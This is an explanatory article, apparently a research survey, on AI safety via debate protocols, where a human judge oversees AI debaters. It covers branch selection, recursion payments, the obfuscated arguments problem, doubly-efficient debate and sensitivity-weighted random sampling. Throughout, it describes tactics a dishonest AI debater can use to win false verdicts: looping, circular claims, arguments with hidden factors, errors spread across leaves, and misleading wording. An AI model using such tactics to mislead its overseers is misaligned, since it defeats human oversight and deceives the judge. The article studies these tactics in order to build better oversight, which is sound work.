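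In all these systems, finding the error is mechanical, because both sides have a full record of the computation and can compare the records to see where they diverge. The program also determines what counts as a step, so nobody can dispute an inference. Two AI systems arguing about the quality of a research project have no such records to compare and no program to settle which inferences are valid.

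### Leaves, minutes and total computation

A debate can reduce the number of leaves the judge checks while increasing the total work. In Verde, for example, both companies do the whole training run. The defender has to be ready to support whichever subclaim the challenger picks, and may need to work out large parts of the tree that never appear in the transcript. The challenger also has to search the tree. Narrowing moves work from the judge to the debaters, which is worthwhile if computing time costs much less than human attention.

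To rule on the final leaf, the judge has to read at least some of the earlier rounds, because a leaf such as "the sample was large enough" means little until the judge knows what the sample was for. Suppose, for illustration, that reading each of the 24 claims takes half a minute, understanding how each of the eight rounds led to the next takes five minutes, and ruling on the leaf takes ten. The debate then takes 62 minutes, 40 of them spent understanding how the rounds connect. Ruling on all 6,561 leaves at the same speed would take almost 1,100 hours.

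That comparison overstates how much work narrowing saves, because nobody would check all 6,561 leaves. A reviewer might instead spend an afternoon on the parts that looked doubtful. To be worth using, a narrowed debate has to produce better verdicts than that reviewer would reach in the same time, or equally good ones in less time.

Guarding against mistakes at the leaf can also take time. If the verdict depends entirely on one leaf and the judge gets one leaf in ten wrong, one verdict in ten will be wrong, however well the debaters argued. A dishonest debater may raise that rate by steering the debate towards leaves that judges tend to get wrong. A majority vote of three judges would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if their mistakes were independent, but it would take three times as much judging time. If the same leaf misleads most people, extra judges help much less. Repeating the whole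 debate also takes more time, especially if the challenger has to pick branches at random.

Developers would also need many debates to train the systems. Irving and his co-authors suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people judge only a minority of the debates. Once the debaters are trained, users could take an answer without holding a debate. The total human time therefore depends on how many debates training needs and how many of them people judge, neither of which can be calculated from q^d.

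None of the work on outsourced computation measures a human judge's time, because the referee is a machine. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors count bits, which are a poor guide to time, since a judge can check one logic gate at a glance but may need an hour to decide whether a survey question was misleading. So these papers don't show how much time, if any, narrowing saves a person judging a debate in ordinary language. Researchers could measure this by giving similar judges the same questions with and without narrowing, and recording how long they take and how often they are right.

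## Who should choose which claim to pursue?

A debate that follows one path through an argument exposes an error only if the path leads to it. After each claim is divided into subclaims, the rules can let the challenger, either debater or the judge choose which subclaim to debate next, or they can require a random choice. These options differ mainly in who has to know where the error is.

### One false leaf among 81

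Suppose a defender supports a false conclusion with three subclaims, supports each of those with three more, and continues this way for four levels. One of the 81 leaves is false, and every inference step is sound. Each level then has exactly one false claim, and these claims form a path from the conclusion to the false leaf. Once someone chooses a true claim to pursue, every claim below it is also true, so a judge who rules correctly will rule for the defender.

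A challenger who always recognises the false subclaim reaches the false leaf every time. If the rules require a random choice of subclaim, the debate follows the false branch one time in three at each level and reaches the false leaf one time in 81.

Now suppose a coin toss at each level decides which debater chooses. An informed challenger who wins the toss picks the false subclaim, but a defender who wins it picks a true one. To keep the debate on a false claim, the challenger has to win all four tosses, which happens one time in 16.

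| How the debate chooses a subclaim | Chance of reaching the false leaf, four levels | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger who always recognises the false one | Certain | Certain |
| Challenger who recognises it nine times in ten | 66% | 43% |
| Coin toss between an informed challenger and the defender | 1 in 16 | 1 in 256 |
| Random choice among the three | 1 in 81 | 1 in 6,561 |

The coin toss does better than random choice only because each claim has more than two subclaims. If each had two, a random choice would also be right half the time. With nine subclaims per claim and four levels, random choice finds the false leaf one time in 6,561, while the coin toss still finds it one time in 16.

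Choosing claims at random works better when an argument fails only if many of its leaf claims are false, or when the random choice is weighted towards the more doubtful branches. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can't find the flaws in large arguments, people can trust only arguments that are small or robust enough for a random search to work.

### Letting the challenger choose

In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, Bob says which half of the range Alice has miscounted. He wins only if the debate ends on a false claim, so he has an incentive to pick the half with the error. Alice therefore can't protect a false total by hiding the mistake in an obscure part of the range.

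Choosing a claim also commits the challenger to it. Irving and his co-authors imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the proof first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. If Alice disputes that, the debate moves to a smaller inference. But if she loses there, she can't switch to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is. She has also accepted everything before that lemma, so the judge can take it as given.

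*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol with an even simpler choice. The defender reports on a computation that involves chance. In each round, it claims how likely the next bit of the computation's record is to be a 1. The challenger may stop the debate at any round, and the judge then rules on that round's claim alone. If the challenger never stops the debate, the defender wins. The challenger therefore loses if it overlooks the one false claim or stops at a true one.

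Under these rules, exposing a single error in an opponent's argument is enough to win, which judges may find unnatural. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and his co-authors worry that a judge who hears Bob make one moving point and one weaker point may go on believing him because of the moving one, even after Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. They suggest telling judges explicitly that one flaw is enough to lose. If an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, they would have debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a piece only if the debater has overstated it.

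The challenger must recognise which of the three subclaims is false at every level, but doesn't need to know at the start which leaf is false. As the table shows, a challenger who is right nine times in ten misses the false leaf in about a third of four-level debates and more than half of eight-level ones.

Developers can give the two debaters equal ability by using two copies of the same AI system. But the defender still decides how to divide the argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a dishonest defender can divide an easy question into subclaims too hard for the challenger to assess. In their protocol, the defender chooses which subclaim to pursue, guided by the challenger's probability estimates.

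Training can improve the challenger's choices only if some of those choices succeed. A challenger who almost never finds the false leaf learns almost nothing about which choices were better, while the defender learns that defending false conclusions usually wins.

### Choosing among contested objections

If either debater may choose, a dishonest defender can choose a subclaim that is true. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues prevent this by allowing only contested objections to go forward.

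Barnes and her co-authors hadn't settled who should choose among the contested objections, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. They could do this because they had assigned the roles and knew which debater was arguing for the wrong answer. Developers training AI systems wouldn't know that, so they couldn't adopt the practice as a rule. It works as a stress test because if the honest debater wins when the dishonest one makes every choice, the honest debater should also win when anyone else chooses.

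In principle, an honest debater passes the test because they object only to false claims and faulty inferences, and contest only objections that are wrong. This puts them on the right side of every contested objection, so it doesn't matter which one the opponent picks. The same is true in every later round, so the honest debater is still on the right side when the judge rules on the last claim.

In the tree with 81 leaves, the honest debater objects to the one false subclaim and leaves the two true ones alone. The dishonest debater can't lead the debate into a true branch, because nobody disputes those branches. They have these options instead:

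- They can contest the objection, which takes the debate down the false branch.
- They can concede it, but then they have given up a subclaim that the conclusion needs.
- They can attack the honest debater's own argument and choose that dispute, but then the honest debater has a true claim to defend.

Under this rule, the honest debater wins every debate even though the dishonest debater makes all the choices, compared with one debate in 16 under the coin toss.

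That result assumes that the honest debater never takes an unsound position. Suppose they know that one of three subclaims is false but not which. If they object to all three, the opponent contests all three and picks one of the two bad objections, which the honest debater must then defend. If they object to one at random, they are right one time in three. If they object to none, the false argument stands. Limiting the choice to contested objections therefore protects an honest debater from a hostile choice only if they can locate the error.

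Conceding an objection is also a tactical decision. Suppose an honest debater faces a wrong objection to a minor point. They think they have a 95% chance of winning if they concede it, but only 80% if the objection decides the debate, because the judge might misunderstand the issue. Conceding is therefore the better choice. Dishonest debaters have the opposite incentive. Barnes and her colleagues note that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

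This makes concessions hard for a judge to interpret. Under the 2019 rules, when no contested objection remains, the judge should assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded if argued out. In the example above, the conceded objection would have succeeded only 20% of the time. Barnes and her co-authors were fairly sure their instruction was wrong but had no replacement. How the judge should interpret a concession depends on when debaters concede, which they decide by predicting the judge's interpretation.

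### Looping and recursion payments

Developers who don't know which debater is honest can treat both alike. In their 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano suggest that each debater propose which claim to pursue next and that one of the two proposals be picked at random. Neither debater then makes every choice, but a dishonest debater can use the choices they do get to keep the debate from ending.

Under the later rules, a dishonest debater can loop by asking the same subquestion again and choosing it whenever they win the draw, so the debate may never reach a claim the judge can understand. Suppose the honest debater needs four choices in a row to reach such a claim, and the dishonest debater returns to the old question after every draw they win. If the draws are fair, the honest debater will need 30 on average to win four in a row, and 510 if the claim is eight choices away.

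Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to ask both debaters, at the end of each round, whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. This deduction is called a recursion payment. The rules then cover three situations.

| Who is willing to pay | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Only one debater | That debater chooses the next claim |
| Both debaters | The rules select one of them at random |
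| Neither debater | The debate ends |

Payments discourage looping without requiring the judge to recognise it. Suppose that winning the verdict is worth 20 points and that the chooser pays one point for each choice. If both debaters always pay and the dishonest one always loops, each debater pays about 15 points on average over the 30 draws. The honest debater wins the verdict and ends up about 5 points ahead, while the dishonest debater loses about 15 points and would have done better not to pay at all.

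The calculation is less favourable if the debate has a limit on rounds, because a dishonest debater may willingly lose points to cause a delay that prevents a verdict. A larger deduction for each choice would discourage this, but it would also take more points from an honest debater with a long argument. If the deduction were six points in the same example, an honest debater with four steps to go would lose 24 points to win 20, even with no interruptions, and would do better to let the debate end.

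### Claims that support each other in a circle

A dishonest debater can also loop without repeating a question word for word, by using claims that support each other. One commenter on *AI safety via market making*, which proposes a training method related to debate, gives a simple example. A system's argument for 8 − 5 = 2 is that 2 + 5 = 8, and its argument for 2 + 5 = 8 is that 8 − 5 = 2. Each equation is a correct rearrangement of the other, but both are false. A judge would notice this immediately, but if the equations were much longer, the judge might be able to check only that they were rearranged correctly.

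A debater can expose a short circular argument by pointing to the earlier round where the same claim appeared. If the circle is longer than the debate, the debate ends before the claim repeats. The commenter hopes that this would produce a stalemate instead of a win for the dishonest debater, and that a debater who warned early that the question couldn't be settled in time would win.

Another participant in the discussion explains how payments should help. The judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it or someone has supported it with an argument that ends in something checkable. When the dishonest debater says 8 − 5 = 2, the honest debater answers 3 and declines to pay. The dishonest debater can pay to continue, but each payment only extends their circular argument. If they stop paying, the judge has two conflicting answers and no support for the false one. If the honest debater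 has a checkable argument for 3, such as counting it out, they pay to present it and win.

If the honest debater has no such argument, neither answer has support and the result is a draw. The dishonest debater doesn't win with a circular argument, but the judge still doesn't know the answer. Payments also don't help a debater work out which branch to choose, so an honest debater who doesn't know where the error is has to pay for a guess.

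### Letting the judge choose

The judge has no stake in who wins and can ask about the step that matters most to the original question. Debaters choose whatever helps them, which may be a slip that hardly affects the conclusion. One reader of the 2019 write-up predicted that a debater trapped on some point would immediately argue that it was irrelevant, which would be harder if the judge had chosen the point. Judges also know which steps they don't follow, and their rulings on those steps would be worth little.

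A judge may not know which claim to pursue, because their doubts depend on what they already know. Irving and his co-authors note that in the holiday debate, the judge might feel sure of Bali until Alice mentions the passport, then sure of Alaska until Bob mentions the expedited service. Before each remark, the judge has no doubts and so would have no reason to choose the subject that turns out to matter. Irving and his co-authors therefore have the debate continue until one side gives up, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

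They also compare debate with amplification, a training method in which a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones for an AI system to answer. Basic amplification assumes that lying is harder than *questioning* a lie, with a person thinking of the questions, whereas debate assumes that lying is harder than *refuting* a lie, with an AI system doing the refuting. The difference is greatest when there are too many possible questions for a person to find the useful one. If a traveller has 1,000 possible destinations, a challenger who knows a better one than the one proposed can name it, and the judge compares the two. Without a challenger, the traveller would have to build up the answer by comparing destinations in pairs, which takes about ten levels.

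A dishonest defender can also influence the judge's choice by wording a true subclaim so that it sounds suspicious and a false one so that it sounds routine. If the judge then picks the false subclaim only one time in five at each level, a four-level debate reaches the false leaf one time in 625, far less often than with random choice.

Experiments in which judges question debaters give some indirect evidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a study by Julian Michael and colleagues in which members of a university debate team argued over questions about long short stories. The judges hadn't read the stories and saw only excerpts that the debaters selected, but they could ask the debaters questions. In the later part of the study, judges answered about 84% of the questions correctly but confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7%.

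The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one person who argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate was about 10 percentage points more accurate, and its transcripts were only 68% as long. Bowman says consultancies ran longer because, with no opponent to raise objections, the judge had to think of many more questions to avoid missing something. This fits the worry that judges will struggle to find the weak point by themselves, but the comparison doesn't isolate that problem, because an opponent does more than help the judge choose questions.

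*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) groups this study with one by Khan and colleagues (2024), which also hid a passage from the judge. It attributes debate's advantage in such experiments to debaters showing the judge evidence from the passage. Neither study tests branch selection, because both compare debate with consultancy rather than comparing ways of choosing a subclaim. A judge in Michael's study could ask about one part of the story and then turn to something else, but a judge who chooses a branch in a narrowing debate gives up the chance to examine the others.

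## What happens when neither debater can find the error?

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, and that they had no fix for it. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

An obfuscated argument leads to a conclusion that both debaters know is false. A few of its steps are faulty, but neither debater knows which ones, and the argument has so many steps that random checks would probably miss the errors. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

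Researchers already knew that finding the best move in a debate might take more computing power than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating physics problems in ordinary language could often construct arguments whose errors neither side could find, so the problem might be common.

### Hiding the factors of a large number

You can quickly prove that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which builds on this idea, works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factor numbers that large.

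Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Both debaters can run a primality test, so both know the number is composite, but the dishonest debater claims it is prime. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, this debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

Suppose 100 intervals cover every number from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048. The smaller prime factor must be in one of them, so 99 of the claims are true and one is false. The challenger picks an interval, the defender divides it into 100 smaller ones, and they repeat this until, after about 154 rounds, the interval contains only one or two numbers.

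A challenger who picked correctly every time would find the factor in 154 choices, so picking correctly is as hard as factoring the number, which the challenger can't do. They have to guess, and will almost certainly guess wrong at least once. At the end, the judge divides RSA-2048 by the last number, finds a remainder, and rules for the dishonest debater, which gets the original question wrong even though the judge is right about the last claim.

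### Exactly one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false conclusion F. As before, the defender supports F with two subclaims, A and "A implies F", exactly one of which is false. The defender then picks two more statements, B and C. The debaters don't know whether A, B or C is true, and give each a 50% chance. The defender supports A with two leaves:

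- (1) B implies A.
- (2) If B implies A, then A is true.

The defender supports "A implies F" with two more:

- (3) C implies that A implies F.
- (4) If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the four leaves is always false.

| Is A true? | What else matters | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
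| No | B is true | (1) |
| No | B is false | (2) |
| Yes | C is true | (3) |
| Yes | C is false | (4) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one in four, so a challenger who chooses blindly finds the false leaf one time in four. Dividing every leaf again in the same way gives eight leaves, exactly one of them false. After d divisions there are 2^d leaves, and a blind choice finds the false one with probability 2^-d, which is one in 1,024 after ten divisions and about one in a million after twenty.

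Each further division also makes each leaf look more reliable. A leaf has a 75% chance of being true after two divisions and a 99.9% chance after ten. This takes the defender very little work, because they write only two new subclaims in each round.

In ordinary language, the defender looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim also has to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many rounds, the defender may be defending a claim that happens to be true. If not, they have a collection of false claims they are allowed to assume, which makes a false conclusion easy to defend.

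### Spreading an error until it disappears

A challenger can also lose when every leaf is slightly wrong. Suppose a candidate lost an election by 500 votes, and a dishonest debater claims that the candidate won by 524. This overstates the margin by 1,024 votes, and there are 1,024 ballot boxes. The debater adds 512 votes to the margin for each half of the boxes, then 256 for each quarter, and so on. After ten divisions, the claimed margin for each box is off by one vote.

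The count in every box is off by one, so the challenger can pick any box and be right that its count is wrong. But if each box contains a few smudged ballots that a fair judge could count either way, the judge can't detect the error. The debater in the prime-counting example couldn't spread the error out like this, because a single extra prime has to go in one half of the range or the other. With the ballots, the evidence of cheating is that the smudged ones were counted for the same side in every box, which nobody can see by looking at one box.

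In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out a similar difficulty with uncertain human judgements. If an argument has a million steps, errors of about one in a million in each step's probability can add up to a large change in the final answer.

### Why the judge can't tell a false argument from a true one

A judge who rules against any long argument that the challenger insists contains an error will also reject sound arguments, because a dishonest challenger can insist the same about them. In the factoring example, the honest debater supports their answer with a proof that the primality test works. They argue that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater can't say which of these steps is wrong, but replies that one must be, because their own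 argument shows that the number is prime.

Obfuscated arguments win if the judge makes the challenger identify the error, but long honest arguments lose if the judge instead accepts a general claim that there is an error somewhere.

Checking a few leaves hardly helps the judge detect an error. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves and its conclusion depends on all of them. If the argument is sound, every leaf is true. If it has one hidden error, a randomly chosen leaf is still true 99.9% of the time. To judge each kind of argument correctly 90% of the time, a judge choosing leaves at random would have to check 911 of them.

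Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better for an argument like this if it can use human judgement only by asking for rulings on individual questions. Even if an honest challenger helps and the judge can see the whole argument tree, the two must together check at least 80% of the leaves to be right nine times in ten. The proof assumes that the answer to one leaf gives no information about the others. Some famous theorems about checking proofs get around this kind of limit by using the internal workings of the procedure that gives the answers, but Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to work for human judgement.

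Asking the debaters for probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. The honest challenger says each leaf has a one in 1,024 chance of being false, and the defender says the chance is practically zero, so the judge has to decide whether a step is 99.9% or 100% certain. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote, the largest disagreement about a leaf was between 96% and about 100%. They thought judges would often need to be at least 99% sure to rule correctly, which was probably too much to ask.

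### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Before 2020, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could check an argument of any size if a person could understand each step. The PSPACE result supported this only for debaters with unlimited computing power, but they thought a real debater's understanding of a subject might guide it to the right branch. For example, an AI system might know from patterns it learned in training that an answer is wrong, and then show the judge the relevant part of the argument. An obfuscated argument prevents this because the dishonest debater divides the problem in a way that doesn't match what the other system knows.

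Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. In complexity theory, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the range of trustworthy answers from PSPACE to a class called MA. A yes-or-no question is in MA if a "yes" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time program can check using random numbers, with a small chance of error. The debaters have to be able to write out the whole proof. Barnes and Christiano add that if developers can have the whole proof written out, they could skip the complicated debate and have a model trained to imitate human judges check every step.

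Random checks still work for small or robust arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,024 leaves and is false only if at least a quarter of them are false. If the conclusion is false, ten random checks have about a 94% chance of finding a false leaf. If a single false leaf could overturn the conclusion, ten checks would have only a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough for this.

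The problem also affects the case for relying on debate to make AI systems safe. Buhl and colleagues present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, and one of its requirements is that there are no obfuscated arguments.

### Could judges learn to recognise these arguments?

One objection is that obfuscated arguments might look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano agree that the factoring argument does, and they don't expect it to cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. Failing to find an error in the proof is therefore some evidence that it has none, but failing to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime.

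Researchers found honest and obfuscated arguments in physics harder to tell apart. Obfuscated arguments are long and complicated, and one error can ruin them, but the same is true of many honest arguments. Mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years, so even experts can miss an error in an argument that looks normal.

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report asked whether other experts could find the errors in the physics arguments. They replied that nobody had tested this systematically. Their claim that the arguments are hard to distinguish therefore rests mainly on their own attempts. They also pointed out that an expert who finds an argument suspicious must be able to explain why to the judge.

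The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano called this the obvious next step, but they worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to justify the feeling step by step. The new debate would then depend on intuitions like this, which debate handles badly.

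Obfuscated arguments may also be harder to build than the factoring example suggests. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about doubly-efficient debate research, noted that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves without contradicting themselves. This is easy with factors but may be difficult in most subjects. The reply was that weaker versions are common, because whenever someone asks for the best option, there may be a better one that nobody has found yet. In most of these cases, more computing time would let the challenger find the better option, whereas with factoring, extra time reveals nothing useful until the challenger finds a factor.

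### Testing the defender on a planted problem

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way for the challenger to show that the defender is bluffing. The challenger multiplies two large primes of their own and picks an interval that contains one of them. They ask a fresh copy of the defender, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in that interval. If the copy says no, the challenger reveals the prime and wins.

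The test works only if the copy can't tell the planted number from one that came up in the debate. A commenter asked what would happen if the copy said it didn't know. According to the reply, this should count as evidence that the defender doesn't know the answer to the original question either, but only if the two problems are similarly difficult. The researchers hadn't found a useful way to define that similarity.

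For some problems, the challenger can't create a planted version. In one kind of puzzle, the solver must find an input that a hash function turns into a value fixed in advance. Making such a puzzle with a known solution takes as much work as solving it. If the challenger may choose the value, they can easily make one by hashing any input and using the result as the value.

### Writing out the whole argument

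Another reader of the 2020 report suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote an unsupported statement from the other. Barnes and Christiano replied that this works, and is close to how they would expect to run debates in practice, but only if the arguments are short enough to write out.

Doubly-efficient debate is a precise version of this idea, with no recursion. As in the circuit method, the defender writes out every step, the challenger points to one they say is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. But some steps may need human judgement, so the defender predicts what a person would say at each of them, and the judge asks for at most one human judgement. The defender wins if the disputed step is right; otherwise, the challenger wins.

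The defender can no longer replace an easy question with subclaims that nobody can assess. A person could judge every step, and the protocol assumes the debaters can predict those judgements, so an honest challenger can find any error by checking the steps in order. The dishonest debater in the factoring example would have to write out about 10^308 divisions, one for each possible factor, which is impossible.

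If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the argument's length. If people always answer the same question in the same way, the honest debater wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma could cost millions. A person would need to check only a few sentences to give feedback on the whole contract.

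*How to Avoid Debate*, which studies proofs by a single AI system, objects that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need equally capable systems, since the honest one only has to be able to go through the T steps. But it does need one system to be honest and to predict human judgements accurately.

### When human judgements vary

People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also designed a version for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The defender decides whether to include each study and predicts how likely a person is to say the study has a clear flaw. Suppose the defender leaves out a study and predicts 75%. If the challenger disputes the figure, the researchers ask many people, and the defender wins if close to three-quarters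 of them see a clear flaw.

The honest side wins this version at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. The guarantee depends on a number, K, that measures how much small changes in human judgements can affect the conclusion. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which means well below 1,000 for an argument with a million steps. This version therefore saves little or nothing on arguments in which tiny errors at every step can reverse the conclusion, as in the election example.

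A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With the paper's constants, the judge needs about 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step, even when K is 1. Constants in proofs like this are usually chosen for convenience, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, so the 20 million figure isn't an estimate of what a real system would need. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the method would be practical.

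*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that even when this protocol produces a correct verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge learns. A debater who truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked about the cause. The paper proposes letting the challenger object to a small but consistent bias across several rounds, even if no single round is wrong enough for the debater to lose. This limits the debater's freedom but gives the judge more to check.

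### What debaters lose without recursion

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the written argument. In the pull request example, the programmer would have to explain in detail why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, because recursion would let the debaters examine only the part in dispute. Li and colleagues note that the method can reduce the judge's work on an argument tree to a single ruling, but the debaters' work still grows with the number of leaves.

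An AI system may also have learned much more than it can write out in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a system that has learned shortcuts from its training data, so that each of its steps stands for many that a person could follow. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Doubly-efficient debate needs all 1,000,000 steps. With recursion, the defender would write out the system's 1,000 steps, the challenger would pick one, and the defender would explain only that one in another 1,000 steps, for a total of 2,000.

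That saving depends on the challenger knowing which of the 1,000 steps to pick. If neither debater knows, the challenger has to examine the explanation of every step, which brings the total back to about 1,000,000. Later protocols are designed to keep the saving without requiring the challenger to find the error, either by having the challenger sample subclaims at random or by letting the defender choose one.

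## Can random sampling replace finding the error?

Random sampling can replace finding the error if the conclusion would still hold when a few of the claims supporting it are wrong. To defend a false conclusion, a dishonest defender then has to give many wrong answers, so checking one answer at random has a fair chance of finding an error.

Li and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in October 2026. The challenger must understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims but doesn't need to know which are false. The protocol can therefore work even when neither debater can find the error.

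### The rules

Everyone agrees in advance on the rule for combining answers, the number of rounds (d), and a limit on sensitivity (ρ). Each round has three steps.

1. The defender divides the current claim into subclaims and answers each one yes or no. As before, the defender loses if the rule doesn't turn those answers into the conclusion they are defending.
2. The challenger calculates how easily errors in those answers could reverse the conclusion. If the result is above the limit, the defender loses.
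3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The next round is about the defender's answer to that subclaim.

After the last round, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim, and the defender wins if their answer matches the ruling. A challenger gains nothing by rigging the random draw against an honest defender, because every answer the challenger could pick is correct. A challenger also can't win by falsely claiming that an argument is too sensitive, because anyone can check that claim by repeating the calculation.

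### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose a claim stands if at least two of three witnesses support it, and the defender says all three do. The claim still stands if one witness doesn't support it, but falls if two don't. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing the answers to all of them at once would reverse the conclusion, so here the subclaims about any two witnesses form a sensitive block.

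Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks, no two of which share a subclaim. With three witnesses it is 1, because any two pairs share a witness. Fractional block sensitivity lets blocks overlap but gives each a weight. It is the largest possible total weight, provided that the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. Each witness belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair can have a weight of ½, for a total of 1.5.

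In general, finding the largest possible total is a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a sum subject to limits on other sums. If w(B) is the weight of block B, the program is:

- maximise the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks
- with every w(B) at least 0
- and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it adding up to at most 1.

As *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes, allowing only whole-number weights gives ordinary block sensitivity again.

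Every linear program has a partner called its dual. This one's dual puts the weights on subclaims instead of blocks. If t(i) is the weight of subclaim i, the dual is:

- minimise the sum of t(i) over all subclaims
- with every t(i) at least 0
- and, for each sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims in it adding up to at least 1.

The best solution gives each witness a weight of ½. Any pair then has a total weight of 1, and all three have 1.5, the same answer as before. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing blocks and hitting every block, and explains that their best values are always equal.

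The challenger turns the dual solution into probabilities by dividing each weight by the total. Each witness has weight ½ out of a total of 1.5, so the challenger picks each with probability one-third. If the claim is false, the defender must be wrong about at least two witnesses, and the challenger picks one of those with probability at least two-thirds. In general, every sensitive block has weight at least 1, so if the total is ρ, a draw lands inside any given block with probability at least 1/ρ.

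The first program shows why no other way of sampling would do better. A dishonest defender can choose one of the three pairs of witnesses at random, with equal probability, and lie about both witnesses in it. Whichever witness the challenger picks then has a two-in-three chance of being false.

### Sixty-six studies out of 99

In the literature-review example from Li and colleagues, the claim needs support from a majority of 99 studies, and the defender says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, which makes the sensitivity 66/17, or about 3.9, so one random draw catches a lie about one time in four.

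The same calculation gives very different results for other counts.

| Studies said to support the claim | False answers needed if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Chance that one draw finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With a limit of 4, the defender needs at least 66 supporting studies. A defender who has found only 60 would have to add six bad ones and risk losing over one of them.

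Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. To be certain of finding a lie among the 66 studies, the challenger would have to check 50, because 49 checks could miss all 17 false ones.

### Uniform and weighted draws

The challenger never draws any of the 33 studies that the defender says don't support the claim. These studies have zero weight because changing their answers to yes would only strengthen the majority. If the challenger drew from all 99 studies with equal probability, the chance of finding a lie could be as low as 17 in 99, or 17%, compared with 26% when the 33 are excluded.

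The difference grows when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires that all the studies measured the same thing, and the defender adds this as a hundredth subclaim. If it is false, that alone can overturn the conclusion, so its weight is 1, while each supporting study still has a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to about 4.9, so the challenger picks the extra subclaim about 20% of the time and each supporting study about 1.2% of the time. A defender who lies about the extra subclaim has about a 20% chance of being caught, the same as one who lies about 17 supporting studies. If all 100 subclaims were equally likely to be picked, the chance of catching the lie about the extra subclaim would be only 1%.

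Other researchers have used uniform draws to check a single AI system with no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction, ε, of the answers it relies on are wrong. To change the result, a cheat has to falsify more than that fraction, so random checks find a false answer within 1/ε attempts on average. Li and colleagues show that robust computations are a special case of arguments with low sensitivity, since giving all the answers equal weight produces a total of at most 1/ε.

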